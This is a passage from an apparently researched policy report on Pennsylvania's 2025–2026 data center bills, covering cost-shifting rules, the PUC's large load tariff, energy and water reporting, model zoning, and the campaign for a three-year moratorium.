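The original bill was five pages long. It went to the House Energy Committee on 4 September 2025, and the committee held a hearing on it in October. The Allegheny Front's *Pa. lawmakers consider rules for data centers; industry warns of over-regulation* quoted the committee's chair, Elizabeth Fiedler, a Philadelphia Democrat, as saying that data centers could bring jobs and tax revenue but also needed huge amounts of energy.

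On 2 February 2026 the committee replaced the bill's whole text. The new version applied to any "large load user" instead of only data centers. It let the PUC require interruptible service, under which the utility can cut a customer's supply when power is short. It also added a charge on large users' electricity to pay for local energy projects.

Martin Causer, the committee's senior Republican, said the amendment had taken the bill from "problematic" to "dangerous", according to PA Environment Daily's *House Committee OKs Bill To Give PUC More Authority To Regulate A.I* (2026). He objected that the bill would now regulate and tax manufacturers, few of which could accept power interruptions. He also called for more energy production and warned of lost investment, as he had at the House hearing in January. Fiedler answered that the amendment drew on advice from dozens of groups, including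 the state's consumer advocate, and gave customers better protection. The committee approved it 14–12, with every Republican opposed.

The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry, which represents about 12,000 companies, also opposed the February version. In *Oppose H.B. 1834* (Brinton, 2026), the chamber objected to a separate rate structure for large users and to mandatory curtailment.

The full House took up the bill on 23 March. Members rejected an amendment from Causer, 97–102, and one from the Republican leader, Jesse Topper, 95–104, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. They then adopted Fiedler's amendment, 102–97. The version that passed was again about commercial data centers, with the rising clean energy shares.

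The Appropriations Committee approved the bill 22–15 the next day, and the House passed it later that day with every Democrat and two Republicans in favor.

 

The two Republicans, Kathleen Tomlinson and Joe Hogan, faced reelection that year in competitive districts in Bucks County, where developers had proposed at least two data centers. Most of their colleagues argued that the bill would deter investment and did nothing for municipalities, where most of the fights over data centers were taking place. Topper still told the House he thought the parties could agree on a final bill to protect ratepayers and encourage investment.

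Governor Shapiro's administration had worked with Matzie on the bill, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Legislation to Codify Governor Shapiro's GRID Standards Introduced in Pennsylvania House*. It also had the support of the consumer advocate, several environmental groups and the head of the state's building trades unions, whose members would build the data centers and the new power plants.

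On 31 March the bill went to the Senate's Consumer Protection and Professional Licensure Committee. A Senate bill with the same title followed on 20 May and went to the same committee, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1323*. Neither reached a vote in the Senate, whose leaders would not take up data center bills one at a time.

### Costs the bill could not reach

Sean O'Leary, a researcher at the Ohio River Valley Institute, thought the House bill did a good job with costs that come directly from data centers. But he told PA Environment Daily that it would not fully protect customers from three indirect costs: capacity, fuel, and grid costs that utilities recover through a charge on each kilowatt-hour.

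Capacity is the largest problem. If a new campus raises the price in PJM's capacity auction, everyone in the region pays more, including the campus. No Pennsylvania utility has shifted a cost from one customer to another in that case, so a ban on cost pass-through would not prevent the increase.

Fuel costs spread in much the same way. Data centers increase power plants' demand for natural gas, and a higher gas price raises the cost of electricity for all buyers.

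If a utility with a million customers divided the canceled campus's first-year cost of $6.3 million equally among them, each would pay about 53 cents a month. By comparison, PPL's June 2025 increase in its default supply rate, which came through the wholesale market, cost an average household about $16 a month. Connection costs could add up if many projects failed, and some projects need far more than $60 million of equipment. Even so, the bill would have given households little relief from the increases they had already seen.

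The bill could have helped with wholesale prices indirectly. New power plants would add supply, and data centers that cut their use during a shortage would reduce strain on the grid. O'Leary expected both to lower costs over time.

On the House floor, Matzie said the bill would give the PUC control over "costs attributable to the connection of data centers", according to Route Fifty. This was a more accurate description of the bill than his "one cent" remark.

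### The industry's objections

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, agrees that data centers should pay for the lines, substations and power plants they need. It opposed the bill for other reasons, which it gave in a letter to the House Energy Committee on 22 October 2025 and repeated after the bill changed.

The coalition mainly objected that the bill singled out one industry. It argued that electric rates should depend on how much power a customer uses, and when, rather than on what the customer does with it, because a factory and a data center with the same pattern of demand put the same burden on the grid. Reason Foundation's *Pennsylvania House Bill 1834 would single out data centers* took a similar position and noted that Stephen DeFrank, the PUC's chairman, had also recommended covering large users generally.

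Matzie replied that customers normally share the cost of new poles and wires because these improve the system for all of them, but "that's not the case with data centers," whose equipment does not help anyone else (Pennsylvania House Democrats, *Pennsylvania House passes Matzie bill to protect utility consumers*).

His argument justifies charging data centers for their own substations, but it applies equally to a steel mill that needs one. The better reason to focus on data centers is that they account for most of the sudden growth in demand, and many of the proposed ones may never open. The House had tried a broader bill in February, and Causer attacked it for including manufacturers. By March, the Pennsylvania Chamber was objecting that a draft amendment singled out data centers, as Brinton (2026) told House members in *Oppose HB 1834*. The chamber had also opposed the bill when it covered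 all large users, so changing its scope again would probably not have won over business groups.

The coalition's second complaint was that the bill was too prescriptive. It argued in its letter that dividing a utility's costs is technical work, which the PUC could do better through public proceedings than legislators could in a statute. This is a fair criticism of the clean energy percentages, which the bill would have fixed through 2035. It is a weaker criticism of the deposits and exit fees, because the bill left most of those details to the PUC.

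Another objection in the letter was that utilities would collect more from data centers than it cost to serve them. Payments for heating assistance fit that description. Supporters could answer that the payments would partly compensate poor households for wholesale price increases that data centers cause but no utility can charge back to them.

According to the coalition, data centers can lower other customers' rates. A utility has to maintain its wires whether or not a new campus opens, and a campus that pays toward that fixed cost leaves less for other customers to pay. The letter cited testimony from PPL and an estimate by PG&E, a California utility, that 10,000 MW of new data centers could cut average electricity costs there by more than 10 percent. This can lower distribution rates if the campus pays more than it adds to the utility's costs, but it does not help with capacity costs when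 the region is short of power plants. *Pennsylvania Activists Urge Lawmakers to Help Curb Soaring Electric Bills* (Hurdle, 2026) reported that the industry was still denying in June 2026 that it was the cause of rising bills, though PJM's market monitor had attributed billions of dollars in capacity costs to data centers.

Curtailment was among the coalition's largest concerns. "The internet can't shut off," Dan Diorio, its vice president for state policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer. The coalition pointed out in its letter that hospitals and emergency services depend on data centers. It preferred voluntary programs that pay data centers to reduce their demand.

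The bill would have let data centers switch to backup power instead of shutting down. The more serious problem raised in the letter was that running generators for longer could violate a data center's air permits. Stricter standards for backup generation would not remove that conflict unless regulators coordinated them with the air permit rules or data centers used batteries.

Diorio also warned that companies would build in neighboring states to avoid interruptible service, which would not ease the regional shortage. A data center elsewhere in PJM would indeed draw on the same supply, but it is much harder to say how many companies would leave. The coalition had an interest in stressing the risk, and developers also choose sites for land, fiber connections and how quickly they can get power.

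### The PUC's model for large users

The coalition and the chamber both wanted legislators to leave the matter to the PUC, which was already working on it. On 30 April 2026, five weeks after the House vote, the commissioners adopted a model tariff, a template for utilities' terms of service for very large customers. The final order followed on 12 May, after more than a year of hearings and comments, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Releases Final Order Establishing First-of-Its-Kind Large Load Model Tariff Framework* (2026).

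| | House Bill 1834 | PUC model tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on utilities and data centers | Guidance that utilities may adopt |
| Customers covered | Data centers of 25 MW or more | Any new user of 50 MW or more, or nearby users that total 100 MW |
| Grid upgrades | Data center pays; no cost pass-through | Customer pays for upgrades that its connection makes necessary |
| Power shortages | Data center cuts its use or runs on backup power | Interruptible service is optional |
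| Clean energy | 10% in 2027, rising to 32% in 2035 | No required share |
| Help for low-income customers | Annual payment to a state program | $250,000 to $1 million a year to the utility's programs |

K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers* (2026) explains that under the model tariff, a new customer pays the full cost of any upgrade the utility would not have needed "but for" that customer, even if others benefit. The only exception is for work already in a long-term plan that the PUC has approved. The customer must also post collateral for the full cost, and the utility can reduce that collateral as the project meets its construction and demand targets.

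According to the Environmental Defense Fund's post *Pennsylvania regulators move to protect utility customers from data center costs* (2026), Pennsylvania may be the first state to direct large users to pay connection costs up front. If the developer in the illustration had done so, its withdrawal would have left no connection cost to recover.

The model also covers a campus that opens but uses less power than planned. The customer signs a contract for at least five years, which begins after a three-to-five-year period of growth. Each month it pays for at least 80 percent of its contracted demand. A 300 MW campus would pay for 240 MW even if it drew only 100 MW.

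If the campus leaves early, it owes either the utility's unrecovered construction costs or all the minimum charges left in the contract, whichever is larger. If it had already paid for its connection and owed minimum charges of $1.5 million a month for another five years, its exit fee would be $90 million.

The industry got several things it had asked for. The model classifies customers by size instead of by industry, allows gradual growth and lets collateral decline as risk falls. Utilities must finish connection studies within six months or refund half the study fee for each 90 days of delay. Customers can also build some upgrades themselves, subject to the utility's standards.

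On some points the model is as protective as the House bill, and its construction terms are more detailed. But each utility decides whether to propose its terms, the PUC rules case by case, and existing large customers can stay on their old terms. K&L Gates notes that the order still matters because utilities can see from it which principles the commissioners favor. The PUC also left important questions for later cases, including how to divide the cost of an upgrade that several large users share.

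The PUC returned to power shortages in September, when the commissioners voted unanimously to have their staff draft clearer rules on which customers utilities should cut off first in an emergency (Gonzalez, 2026, *Public Utility Commission Moves to Address Data Center Impacts on Electric Reliability*). They also planned to consider changing how they set rates and utility profits (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment as data center load*).

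The state's consumer advocate did not think guidance was enough and filed a complaint in November 2026 over PPL's handling of data center costs. The advocate asked for binding rules that would make data centers pay for grid upgrades and prevent their demand from causing outages (Keith, 2026, *PA consumer advocate challenges PPL over data center costs*). The House had voted for binding cost rules in March.

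## The energy and water reporting bill and the model zoning ordinance, April 2026

Three weeks after the House voted to stop utilities from passing data center costs to other customers, it took up reporting, zoning and water. It passed two bills on 13 April 2026 and a third on 27 April. Each won far more Republican votes than the cost bill, which only two Republicans supported. The vote counts below come from KYW Newsradio's *Pennsylvania House passes bills aimed at regulating data center development* and the roll calls on FastDemocracy.

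| Bill and sponsor | What it would do | House vote | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Bill 2150, Kyle Mullins | Make data centers report their energy and water use every year | 133–68 | 31 |
| House Bill 2151, Kyle Donahue | Have a state body write a model zoning ordinance | 124–77 | 22 |
| House Bill 2246, Joe Webster | Make developers notify DEP before building a data center that would use a lot of water | 116–84 | 14 |

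All three sponsors are Democrats, and every Democrat voted for all three bills. Only Webster's bill would have let the state refuse a project.

### What data centers would report

Mullins's bill originally covered every data center operating in Pennsylvania. In March the House Energy Committee unanimously adopted an amendment and then approved the bill 14–12. The amended version applied to data centers with a peak demand of 10 MW or more, according to BillTrack50's *PA HB2150* (2026). That version would cover nearly all the new proposals but probably few of the data centers already running.

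Each data center would report to DEP by 1 July each year, starting in 2027, covering the previous calendar year. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) reproduces the original bill's list of what each report must contain. A company would give its total energy use by month and source, and its average hourly use during peak load. For water, it would give the total use, source, purpose and highest daily use. It would also forecast its total energy and water demand for the next year and describe any on-site power generation and efforts to save energy or water.

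The peak figures matter because a yearly total can hide the strain on a water system. Suppose a data center uses 36.5 million gallons a year, an average of 100,000 a day, but needs 500,000 on the hottest days. The local system must have enough supply, treatment and pumping for 500,000. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a 2026 paper on data centers and public water systems, reports that a single request for 6 million gallons a day of capacity in Newton County, Georgia, could have used up the county's surplus.

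The public would see much less information than DEP. The department, in consultation with the PUC, would publish a yearly report covering trends in data centers' energy and water use, the environmental effects of data centers, and its recommendations. It would have to release all aggregated and anonymized data, but companies' proprietary information could stay confidential, and the original bill did not define "proprietary". A resident could therefore learn how much energy and water the state's large data centers used in total without learning how much a nearby one used. By contrast, a 2026 Utah law requires the state to publish each new large data center's water withdrawals separately.

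### The $10,000-a-day fine

A data center that failed to report would owe $10,000 a day until it did. The money would go to the local electric utility's assistance program for low-income customers.

Failing to report for 90 days would cost $900,000. For comparison, *Pennsylvania's Power* (Sum and Woluchem, 2026), a brief from the research nonprofit Data & Society, gives the announced cost of three large projects.

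| Project | Announced investment | 90-day fine as a share |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Lancaster County | $6 billion | 0.015% |
| Pennsylvania Digital 1, Carlisle area | $15 billion | 0.006% |
| Amazon, Luzerne and Bucks counties | $20 billion | 0.0045% |

Amazon's investment covers more than one campus, and each could face its own fine, but the shares would still be tiny.

It is fairer to compare the fine with daily running costs. At the $325 price from PJM's July 2026 auction, capacity for a 300 MW campus costs about $97,500 a day, nearly ten times the fine. For a 10 MW data center, the smallest the bill covers, capacity costs $3,250 a day, about a third of the fine. A flat penalty would therefore be largest, relative to running costs, for the companies that affect the grid least.

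The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry thought the fine far too high for a late report. Brinton (2026), in *Public Hearing on House Bill 2150 and House Bill 2151*, warned that a merger or a change of software could delay a filing and leave a company owing hundreds of thousands of dollars, though it had harmed nobody. The objection is partly valid for smaller operators, and a short grace period would resolve most of it. Utah's regulators give one by first notifying a company that its report is missing. They then charge up to $100 a day, so another 90 days without filing would cost at most $9,000. Pennsylvania's fine is much more likely to get a careless company to file, but a large company that badly wanted to keep its figures secret could still afford $3.65 million a year.

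### How much water data centers use

Reporters and campaigners in Pennsylvania usually put a data center's water use at 300,000 to 5 million gallons a day, a range that combines estimates for different kinds of data centers. Nature Forward's *Data Centers and Water Use* gives an average of 300,000 to 500,000 gallons for "enterprise" data centers, which serve one organization, and 1 to 5 million for large hyperscale ones. The Allegheny Front's *Pa. water supply could be strained by new data centers* attributes the 5 million figure to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a nonprofit, which gives it as the most that a single data center can evaporate. The institute compares it to the water use of a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people, a loose comparison because it implies anywhere from 100 to 500 gallons per person a day.

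A rough calculation shows that the hyperscale range is plausible for a campus that cools its servers by evaporation. Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. One megawatt running for a day produces 86,400 megajoules, and evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.43 megajoules:

*86,400 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 35,600 kilograms, or about 9,400 gallons per megawatt per day*

Cooling 100 MW entirely by evaporation would take about 940,000 gallons a day, and cooling 500 MW would take about 4.7 million.

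Most data centers don't fit that simple case. Penn State Extension reproduces Google's figures for its data centers near Pennsylvania. Three in Virginia withdrew much less water in 2024 than the hyperscale range suggests. The table converts yearly totals to daily averages.

| Data center | Gallons per day | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Project Hazelnut, Luzerne County | 2.8 million | Estimate for a proposed campus |
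| Google, Sterling, Virginia | 550,000 | Reported withdrawals, 2024 |
| Proposed campus, Cumberland County (1,350 MW) | 400,000 | Amount approved |
| Google, Bristow, Virginia | 289,000 | Reported withdrawals, 2024 |
| Google, Ashburn, Virginia | 163,000 | Reported withdrawals, 2024 |
| Project Washington, Delaware City, Delaware | 35,000 | Company forecast |

The Cumberland County campus, whose figures come from the Pennsylvania DEP, would be one of the largest in the state. Its 400,000 gallons a day could remove the heat from only about 43 MW, or 3 percent of its demand, so it would have to remove nearly all its heat some other way. Government Technology reported that some people at a township water authority's meeting doubted that 400,000 gallons a day could cool a proposed data center.

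A data center's water use depends on its cooling system. Evaporative towers constantly lose water to the air and have to replace it. A closed-loop system circulates the same water between the servers and outdoor equipment that releases the heat. Project Washington would need 600,000 gallons to fill its loop once and about 12.7 million gallons a year for all other uses, according to the developer's figures in WHYY's *How much water do data centers use?*. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission's *Conserving Our Water Resources While Advancing the Technology of Tomorrow* recommends dry cooling, which relies on air, and hybrid systems, which use water only part of the time. Power plants in the river's basin already use both.

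Saving water this way can take more electricity. The Penn State Institute of Energy and the Environment says that the fans and chillers in air-cooled systems use a lot of power and that cooling needs rise sharply in Pennsylvania's hot, humid summers, when the grid is often short of capacity. Power plants also use water. A data center's indirect water use, away from the site, is two to three times its direct use or more, according to DEP's figures. Mullins's bill would count only the water used on site, but DEP would see each data center's water and energy figures together and could spot a company that had cut one by raising the other.

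### Notice before construction

Webster's bill would give the state information while a developer could still change its plans. It would apply to a data center expected to consume more than 100,000 gallons of water a day over 30 days. Water is "consumed" if it does not return to its source, usually because it evaporates.

The developer would have to tell DEP where the water would come from and the most it expected to use and discharge in a day, a month and a year. It would also have to submit evidence that the withdrawal would not harm other users or the source. DEP would have 30 days to describe any limits on the water available at the site. The Pennsylvania House Environmental and Natural Resource Protection Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) includes the bill's full text.

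The stronger provisions would apply when the developer sought a water pollution permit. DEP could require an aquifer test, in which engineers pump from a well and measure the effect on nearby groundwater. The department would have to check that the project would not reduce neighbors' water supply or raise their water costs, including for those with private wells. If it found a "reasonably foreseeable risk of adverse impact" on other water users, streams or wetlands, it would have to deny the permit. The developer could appeal to the state's Environmental Hearing Board.

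DEP would also require monitoring of water sources after construction, though the bill did not say how often. If a data center caused neighbors' wells to begin failing, the department would have to make the center stop withdrawing water until it fixed the problem. A campus with evaporative cooling and no other source of water might then have to shut down servers.

These would be new powers for the state. According to the committee's staff, Pennsylvania has no authority to regulate water withdrawals, which is typical of states east of the Mississippi. Two interstate agencies regulate them in the Susquehanna and Delaware river basins, though. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission requires approval for any user that consumes more than 20,000 gallons a day, a fifth of the bill's threshold, even if the water comes from a public system.

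Jack Rader, the committee's senior Republican, argued that the Delaware commission was set up to handle such questions and that local control of water was better, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026). His argument was reasonable for his own county, Monroe, which lies in the Delaware basin. But most of western Pennsylvania drains toward the Ohio River, outside both commissions' territory, where the bill would have filled a gap.

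Webster called it "a modest bill". He told the committee that data centers would be an important part of the economy and needed some guardrails, The Express (2026) reported, and two Republicans joined the Democrats to approve it 16–10. The rule on denials was less modest than he said, because the text set no minimum size for the harm that would require DEP to refuse a permit, and much would have depended on how regulations defined that harm.

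The chamber objected to the uncertainty this would create for investors. Riggleman (2026) added in *Oppose H.B. 2246* that the bill would move important decisions from local governments to the state and force companies to disclose sensitive plans early, without clear confidentiality. The bill did lack the protection for proprietary information that Mullins's bill had. But it would have left zoning to municipalities, and a township with no power over water withdrawals had little authority to lose.

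The 100,000-gallon threshold would leave out some very large data centers. A campus like Project Washington would use about a third of that amount on average, according to its developer's figures. The threshold would give companies a reason to choose closed-loop cooling, which helps neighbors who depend on wells but could increase demand for electricity.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

Mullins argued that most municipalities were unprepared for data centers and that companies should at least be open about the resources they used. He told PhillyVoice that the reports would inform the public about the industry's effects and help legislators refine the rules later. Robert Routh of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said the state had no systematic way to measure those effects, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *House Energy Committee advances two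 bills strengthening transparency and community protections*.

The reports would be most useful for checking developers' promises. If a developer told a township it would use 400,000 gallons a day and later used 2 million, DEP would know. The department could also compare cooling systems under Pennsylvania conditions, so officials would no longer have to rely on a national range whose high end is more than 16 times its low end.

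Disclosure would do little for the residents who packed zoning hearings in Archbald and Plymouth Township. Mullins said companies should report how much water and power they "plan to use", but his bill required reports only from data centers already operating. By the time a campus filed its first report, the township would have approved it and the developer would have built it. Webster's bill addressed that problem only for water use above its threshold. House Bill 2359, from Democrat Joe Ciresi, would have stopped local governments from signing nondisclosure agreements with developers. That could have given residents information when they most needed it, but the bill was still in the House Energy Committee, according to PennFuture's *Pennsylvania Data Center Legislation Tracker* (2026).

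PennFuture also expected the reports to help the state forecast demand for electricity. They would improve estimates of how much electricity data centers use once they open. But PJM's forecasts are uncertain mainly because nobody knows how many of the proposed data centers will be built, and unbuilt ones would not report. The one-year forecast is also too short for the capacity auctions, because in July 2026 PJM was buying capacity for the year beginning in June 2028.

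Industry groups thought the bill would reveal too much. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told WHYY that competitors could do "a lot of backwards math" with energy and water figures. Someone who knows a data center's power use and type of equipment can estimate how much computing it does. Brinton also raised a security risk, since hospitals, banks and the military rely on data centers and an attacker might use detailed operating data to pick a target. She argued that removing names would not help much in regions with only a few large sites.

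Her point about names is sound, but it also shows a weakness in the bill for residents. If only three data centers in a region qualify, DEP either publishes a regional total that gives a good idea of each one's use or combines so many regions that neighbors learn nothing from the figure. Google publishes yearly water use for individual sites, which suggests that annual totals, at least, are not too sensitive to release. Monthly figures broken down by source would reveal more, so the case for keeping them confidential is stronger.

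Brinton also said the bill would duplicate the environmental reports that most large companies already publish. Google's figures partly support her claim. But a company can change what it includes in a voluntary report or stop publishing it, and the state cannot add up figures that companies calculate in different ways.

If the state did collect the data, the chamber wanted it sent to the Independent Fiscal Office, which analyzes the budget and economy for the legislature, rather than to DEP. Brinton feared that DEP, which enforces environmental law, would use the reports as evidence against companies. Many residents would have seen that as a reason to prefer DEP. Martin Causer, the energy committee's senior Republican, complained that the bill singled out one industry. CNHI reported that he also disliked the PUC's role and the structure of the fines.

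### The model zoning ordinance

Donahue's bill was for municipalities that lacked the staff or lawyers to write data center rules before an application arrived. Under the bill, the state would draft a template and update it every year.

The template would cover building height and size, distance from homes, noise and vibration, landscaping and screens, and emergency planning. Developers would have to study whether there was enough water and document their electrical capacity. Gundlach (2026), in *PA's Proposed Zoning Framework Could Reshape the Data Center Approval Landscape*, notes that a late amendment added community benefits agreements, contracts in which a developer promises a town benefits such as local jobs and apprenticeships.

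A municipality could copy the whole template, take only its noise limits or ignore it. Donahue told the House that the bill did not "override or diminish local control in any way". A mandatory ordinance would have been hard to fit to more than 2,500 municipalities, from cities to farming townships, and would have turned local officials against the bill.

The bill's first version assigned the drafting of the model ordinance to the Department of Community and Economic Development, which recruits businesses to the state. Many opponents of data centers did not trust the department to write it. In a letter to House members on 30 January, *Comment in Opposition to HB2151* (2026), the Delaware Riverkeeper Network and Green Amendments For The Generations argued that the department would favor industry and that the Municipalities Planning Code should not contain special provisions for one kind of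 business. The groups also said the bill attempted to impose the same rules on every community, but its text did not support that claim.

Donahue's constituents objected to the department's role as well. To avoid any appearance of industry pressure, he rewrote the bill and put it in the state's general municipal code. The Local Government Commission, a legislative agency of ten lawmakers from both parties and chambers, would now write the template. According to Huangpu's *What's next for data centers in Pa.?*, the commission would have to consult environmental groups, local governments and state agencies.

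Even after the change, the moratorium campaigners at Food & Water Watch warned on the day the bill passed that developers could cite the template in court as evidence of what is reasonable. "Harrisburg should not be deciding what's reasonable," Ginny Marcille-Kerslake said in the group's *PA House Passes Model Ordinance to Speed Data Center Development* (2026). Physicians for Social Responsibility Pennsylvania, a public health group, argued similarly in *A Slippery Slope* that small towns might weaken their rules to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one they would probably win. It also objected that the commission's members were politicians, not land-use experts.

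If the template recommended a 300-foot buffer from homes and a township required 1,000 feet, a developer challenging the ordinance could argue that the extra 700 feet served only to keep data centers out. The township could answer that the law makes the template optional and that local hills or housing justify a wider buffer. It might well win, but it would have to pay a lawyer. A township that adopted the 300 feet could cite the template in its defense. The effect would depend heavily on how strict the commission made its standards, which nobody could know in April.

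PennFuture supported the bill even though it wanted a statewide moratorium. The group had already written its own model ordinance but thought the commission would reach more local officials. It stressed that municipalities with no data center rules were the most exposed to claims of exclusionary zoning.

The risk of such claims was also one of Donahue's reasons for not seeking a ban. He told PhillyVoice that about 20 years earlier, residents had tried to "just say no" to fracking, the drilling method that opened up the state's natural gas, but had failed to stop it and were left without sensible limits on it. Sum and Woluchem are more hopeful about local resistance and cite at least 25 Pennsylvania municipalities where ordinances had halted proposed fracking.

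The chamber wanted a template that would make approvals more predictable. Brinton asked that data center companies help write it and that it leave out local reporting rules and limits on cooling technology or backup generators. So both sides saw that the template could influence what towns required, even though it was optional.

All three bills went to committee in the Senate. Huangpu reported that Joe Pittman, the Republican majority leader, wanted data centers to be open with their host towns and bring new energy to the grid, but was "not entirely sure" that legislation could achieve this. Legislators later enacted a reporting requirement through the July 2026 budget.

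### Bills to shift power to the state

Opponents distrusted an optional ordinance partly because legislators had also proposed more state control over energy projects and faster permits for data centers. Inside Climate News' *As Tech Groups Predict Huge Pennsylvania Data-Center Growth* covered three of these proposals on 16 April 2026. Sum and Woluchem had criticized all three, along with Donahue's bill, and argued that local authority was one of the few effective tools communities had.

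| Bill | What it would do | Effect on municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 502 (Democratic) | Create a state board to approve large power plants and energy storage | The board could override local zoning |
| Senate Bill 939 (Republican) | Set up an office to promote data centers and speed up their state permits | The original text limited local zoning; an amendment removed this |
| Senate Bill 991 (Republican) | Have DEP choose preapproved data center sites | Construction could start before the usual state review |

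House Bill 502 was part of Governor Shapiro's "Lightning Plan" for energy. Under the bill, a project the board considered critical to a reliable grid could get a certificate overriding any conflicting zoning ordinance. Supporters could argue that the region badly needs power plants and that one township should not be able to block a plant serving millions of people. But residents near a proposed plant would lose their most direct way to object.

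Senate Bill 939 would require DEP to decide within 120 days on permits for large data centers that supply their own power. The Data Center Coalition supported the bill, but PennFuture strongly opposed it, partly because it would also let companies test AI products without following some existing regulations.

Senate Bill 991 would require at least five of the preapproved sites to be power plants that had closed or were about to close. Reusing such land spares farms and forests, but old plants often leave contaminated soil. Sum and Woluchem objected that a developer could start building on an engineer's certification, before getting state permits, and could expose neighbors to that contamination.

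Hazle Township's rejection of Project Hazelnut showed residents the local power they stood to lose. Shapiro had promoted the campus in 2024 when he announced a program for faster state permits, but the township's supervisors unanimously rejected the campus a year later. More than 100 people came to the meeting, many of them worried about the project's water use and their electric bills.

All three bills remained in committee in mid-April. Only House Bill 502 would still have let the state override zoning, and it covered power plants and energy storage, not data centers themselves. But developers planned to run many of the new campuses on natural gas, and the bill would have let the state board approve a gas plant beside a data center even if the township had refused it.

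## The march on the capitol of 22 April 2026 and the case for a three-year halt

Nine days after the House passed the reporting and zoning bills, organizers from 15 community groups called a march on the capitol for 22 April 2026. They wanted a three-year moratorium on new data centers, and some feared that the House bills would not be enough, according to PhillyVoice. Legislators had no moratorium bill to vote on yet. Katie Muth, a Democratic senator, had proposed a three-year halt in February but did not file her bill until 29 May, according to Food & Water Watch's *PA Sen. Muth Introduces Comprehensive Bipartisan Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

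### Who organized the march

Before the march, Smith reported in *Pennsylvania groups rally in Harrisburg against data centers and deportation* that about 150 people from around 15 groups planned to take part. Mary Collier of Pennsylvania Stands Up, one of the groups, said they would meet lawmakers, publicize a new report on large technology companies in the state, and draw attention to Muth's proposal. PhillyVoice interviewed Tammy Murphy of Make the Road PA, which works on immigration. Columbia Scanner's *Rally at Pa. Capitol calls for data center moratorium*, a short notice published the same day, mentioned the marchers' concerns about utility costs and the environment.

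Neither Smith nor PhillyVoice named the other 13 or so groups. Both wrote before the march, so the figure of 150 is a forecast. No attendance count has surfaced, nor has any comment on the march from the governor's office. The closest thing to a response from lawmakers is in the PhillyVoice article, where Kyle Donahue and Kyle Mullins, who sponsored the zoning and reporting bills, argued for regulation.

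The two groups known to have taken part saw data centers as part of a larger dispute over corporate power, and neither was mainly environmental. Four weeks before the march, Pennsylvania Stands Up had brought more than 150 people to the capitol to demand higher taxes on billionaires and large technology companies, and a member of Make the Road's political affiliate spoke about losing health coverage. *We're Standing Up to Billionaires, Will You Join Us?* (PA Stands Up, 2026) also describes a trip members took to Lancaster to oppose a proposed data center.

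Governor Shapiro's office commented in May on a different campaign. The Better Path Coalition and No False Climate Solutions PA had delivered a large placard to his office inviting him to an online town hall about data centers. Their organizer, Karen Feridun, said she never got an answer. A spokesperson told the Altoona Mirror (*Opponents criticize data center plans at meeting*, 2026) that staff had passed the invitation to the scheduling office and that Shapiro could not attend every event. The spokesperson did not address a moratorium.

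### Why three years

Muth chose three years partly for tactical reasons. In an interview with Grid, *State Sen. Katie Muth discusses her push to pause Pennsylvania's data center*, she said she picked that length knowing that other legislators might shorten it. She did not propose a permanent ban because she thought it would be "a non-starter in the legislature".

Campaigners elsewhere had also settled on three years. A New York bill of February 2026 would have imposed a halt of at least three years on permits for data centers able to use 20 MW or more, according to DLA Piper's *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026). In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, declined to sign a bill that legislators had passed and instead ordered a one-year pause on some environmental permits for data centers above 50 MW, as WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*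 explains.

There is also a practical case for a halt of more than one year. Pennsylvania's utility regulator needed over a year to produce even a non-binding model tariff for large users. A three-year halt starting in mid-2026 would also have covered the whole 2027–28 legislative session, so before construction resumed, legislators could have tried again to pass a bill that died in November 2026.

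### Time to study what cannot be undone

Murphy told PhillyVoice that a pause would let people look at alternative sources of energy and see how data centers worked out in other states. Pennsylvanians might then decide that the industry was "not for us", she said, or that they wanted it but with more care. Muth wrote in a February memo to senators that local governments would use the time to assess risks, pass protective ordinances and update their zoning, according to Inside Climate News' *Grassroots Resistance to Data Centers Rises in Pennsylvania*. Bill Gaughan, the Lackawanna County commissioner who had called for a moratorium at the Archbald hearing, also asked for a pause in an open letter to Shapiro, calling it "an act of prudence".

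The argument depends on how hard it is to reverse a mistake. A township that turns down a good project may get another, but one that approves a bad project has to live with the buildings, power lines and noise for decades. "Once it's built, how do you scale it back?" Murphy asked. Waiting is therefore worth more than it would be for an easily reversed decision, provided the township learns something useful in the meantime.

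In Muth's own township, East Vincent in Chester County, a developer proposed a hyperscale data center with its own power generation and battery storage, a little over 420 feet from a long-term care home for veterans. Huangpu (2026) interviewed a resident, Steve Hacker, whose well had run dry during a drought in October 2024. He went 39 days without running water at home and showered at work or the YMCA. The drought had nothing to do with a data center, but Hacker worried about how a large new water user would affect a supply that had already failed once.

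However, waiting could cost the area tax revenue. Brian O'Neill estimated that his proposed data center in Plymouth Township would bring in $21 million a year in taxes. If he was right, a three-year delay would put off $63 million, and the area would lose $21 million every year if the project moved elsewhere. This is a developer's estimate, and residents might gladly give up the money, but a fair comparison has to include the revenue.

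It is also unclear how much Pennsylvania would learn from a halt. Its operating data centers are mostly small, so a halt on hyperscale construction would leave the state with few large ones to study beyond those already being built. Officials would have to rely on evidence from places such as Virginia, and legislators could use that evidence now to write rules without a halt. Brookings, a policy research institute, argues that moratoriums work only if officials use the time to gather data, improve transparency and get legislators, companies and residents to work together. Hochul's order assigned New York's Department of Public Service to study energy, water and air quality.

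Supporters of a halt answer that officials will not do this work unless they have to. PSR Pennsylvania, the state branch of Physicians for Social Responsibility, backed Muth's bill in June partly because it would force decision-makers to do proper research. That may be too optimistic, because a legislature that wanted development to resume could let the three years run out without doing the research.

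### Boom and bust

Murphy also said that if demand for data centers collapsed, land that "could have been developed for wiser economic use" might lie vacant.

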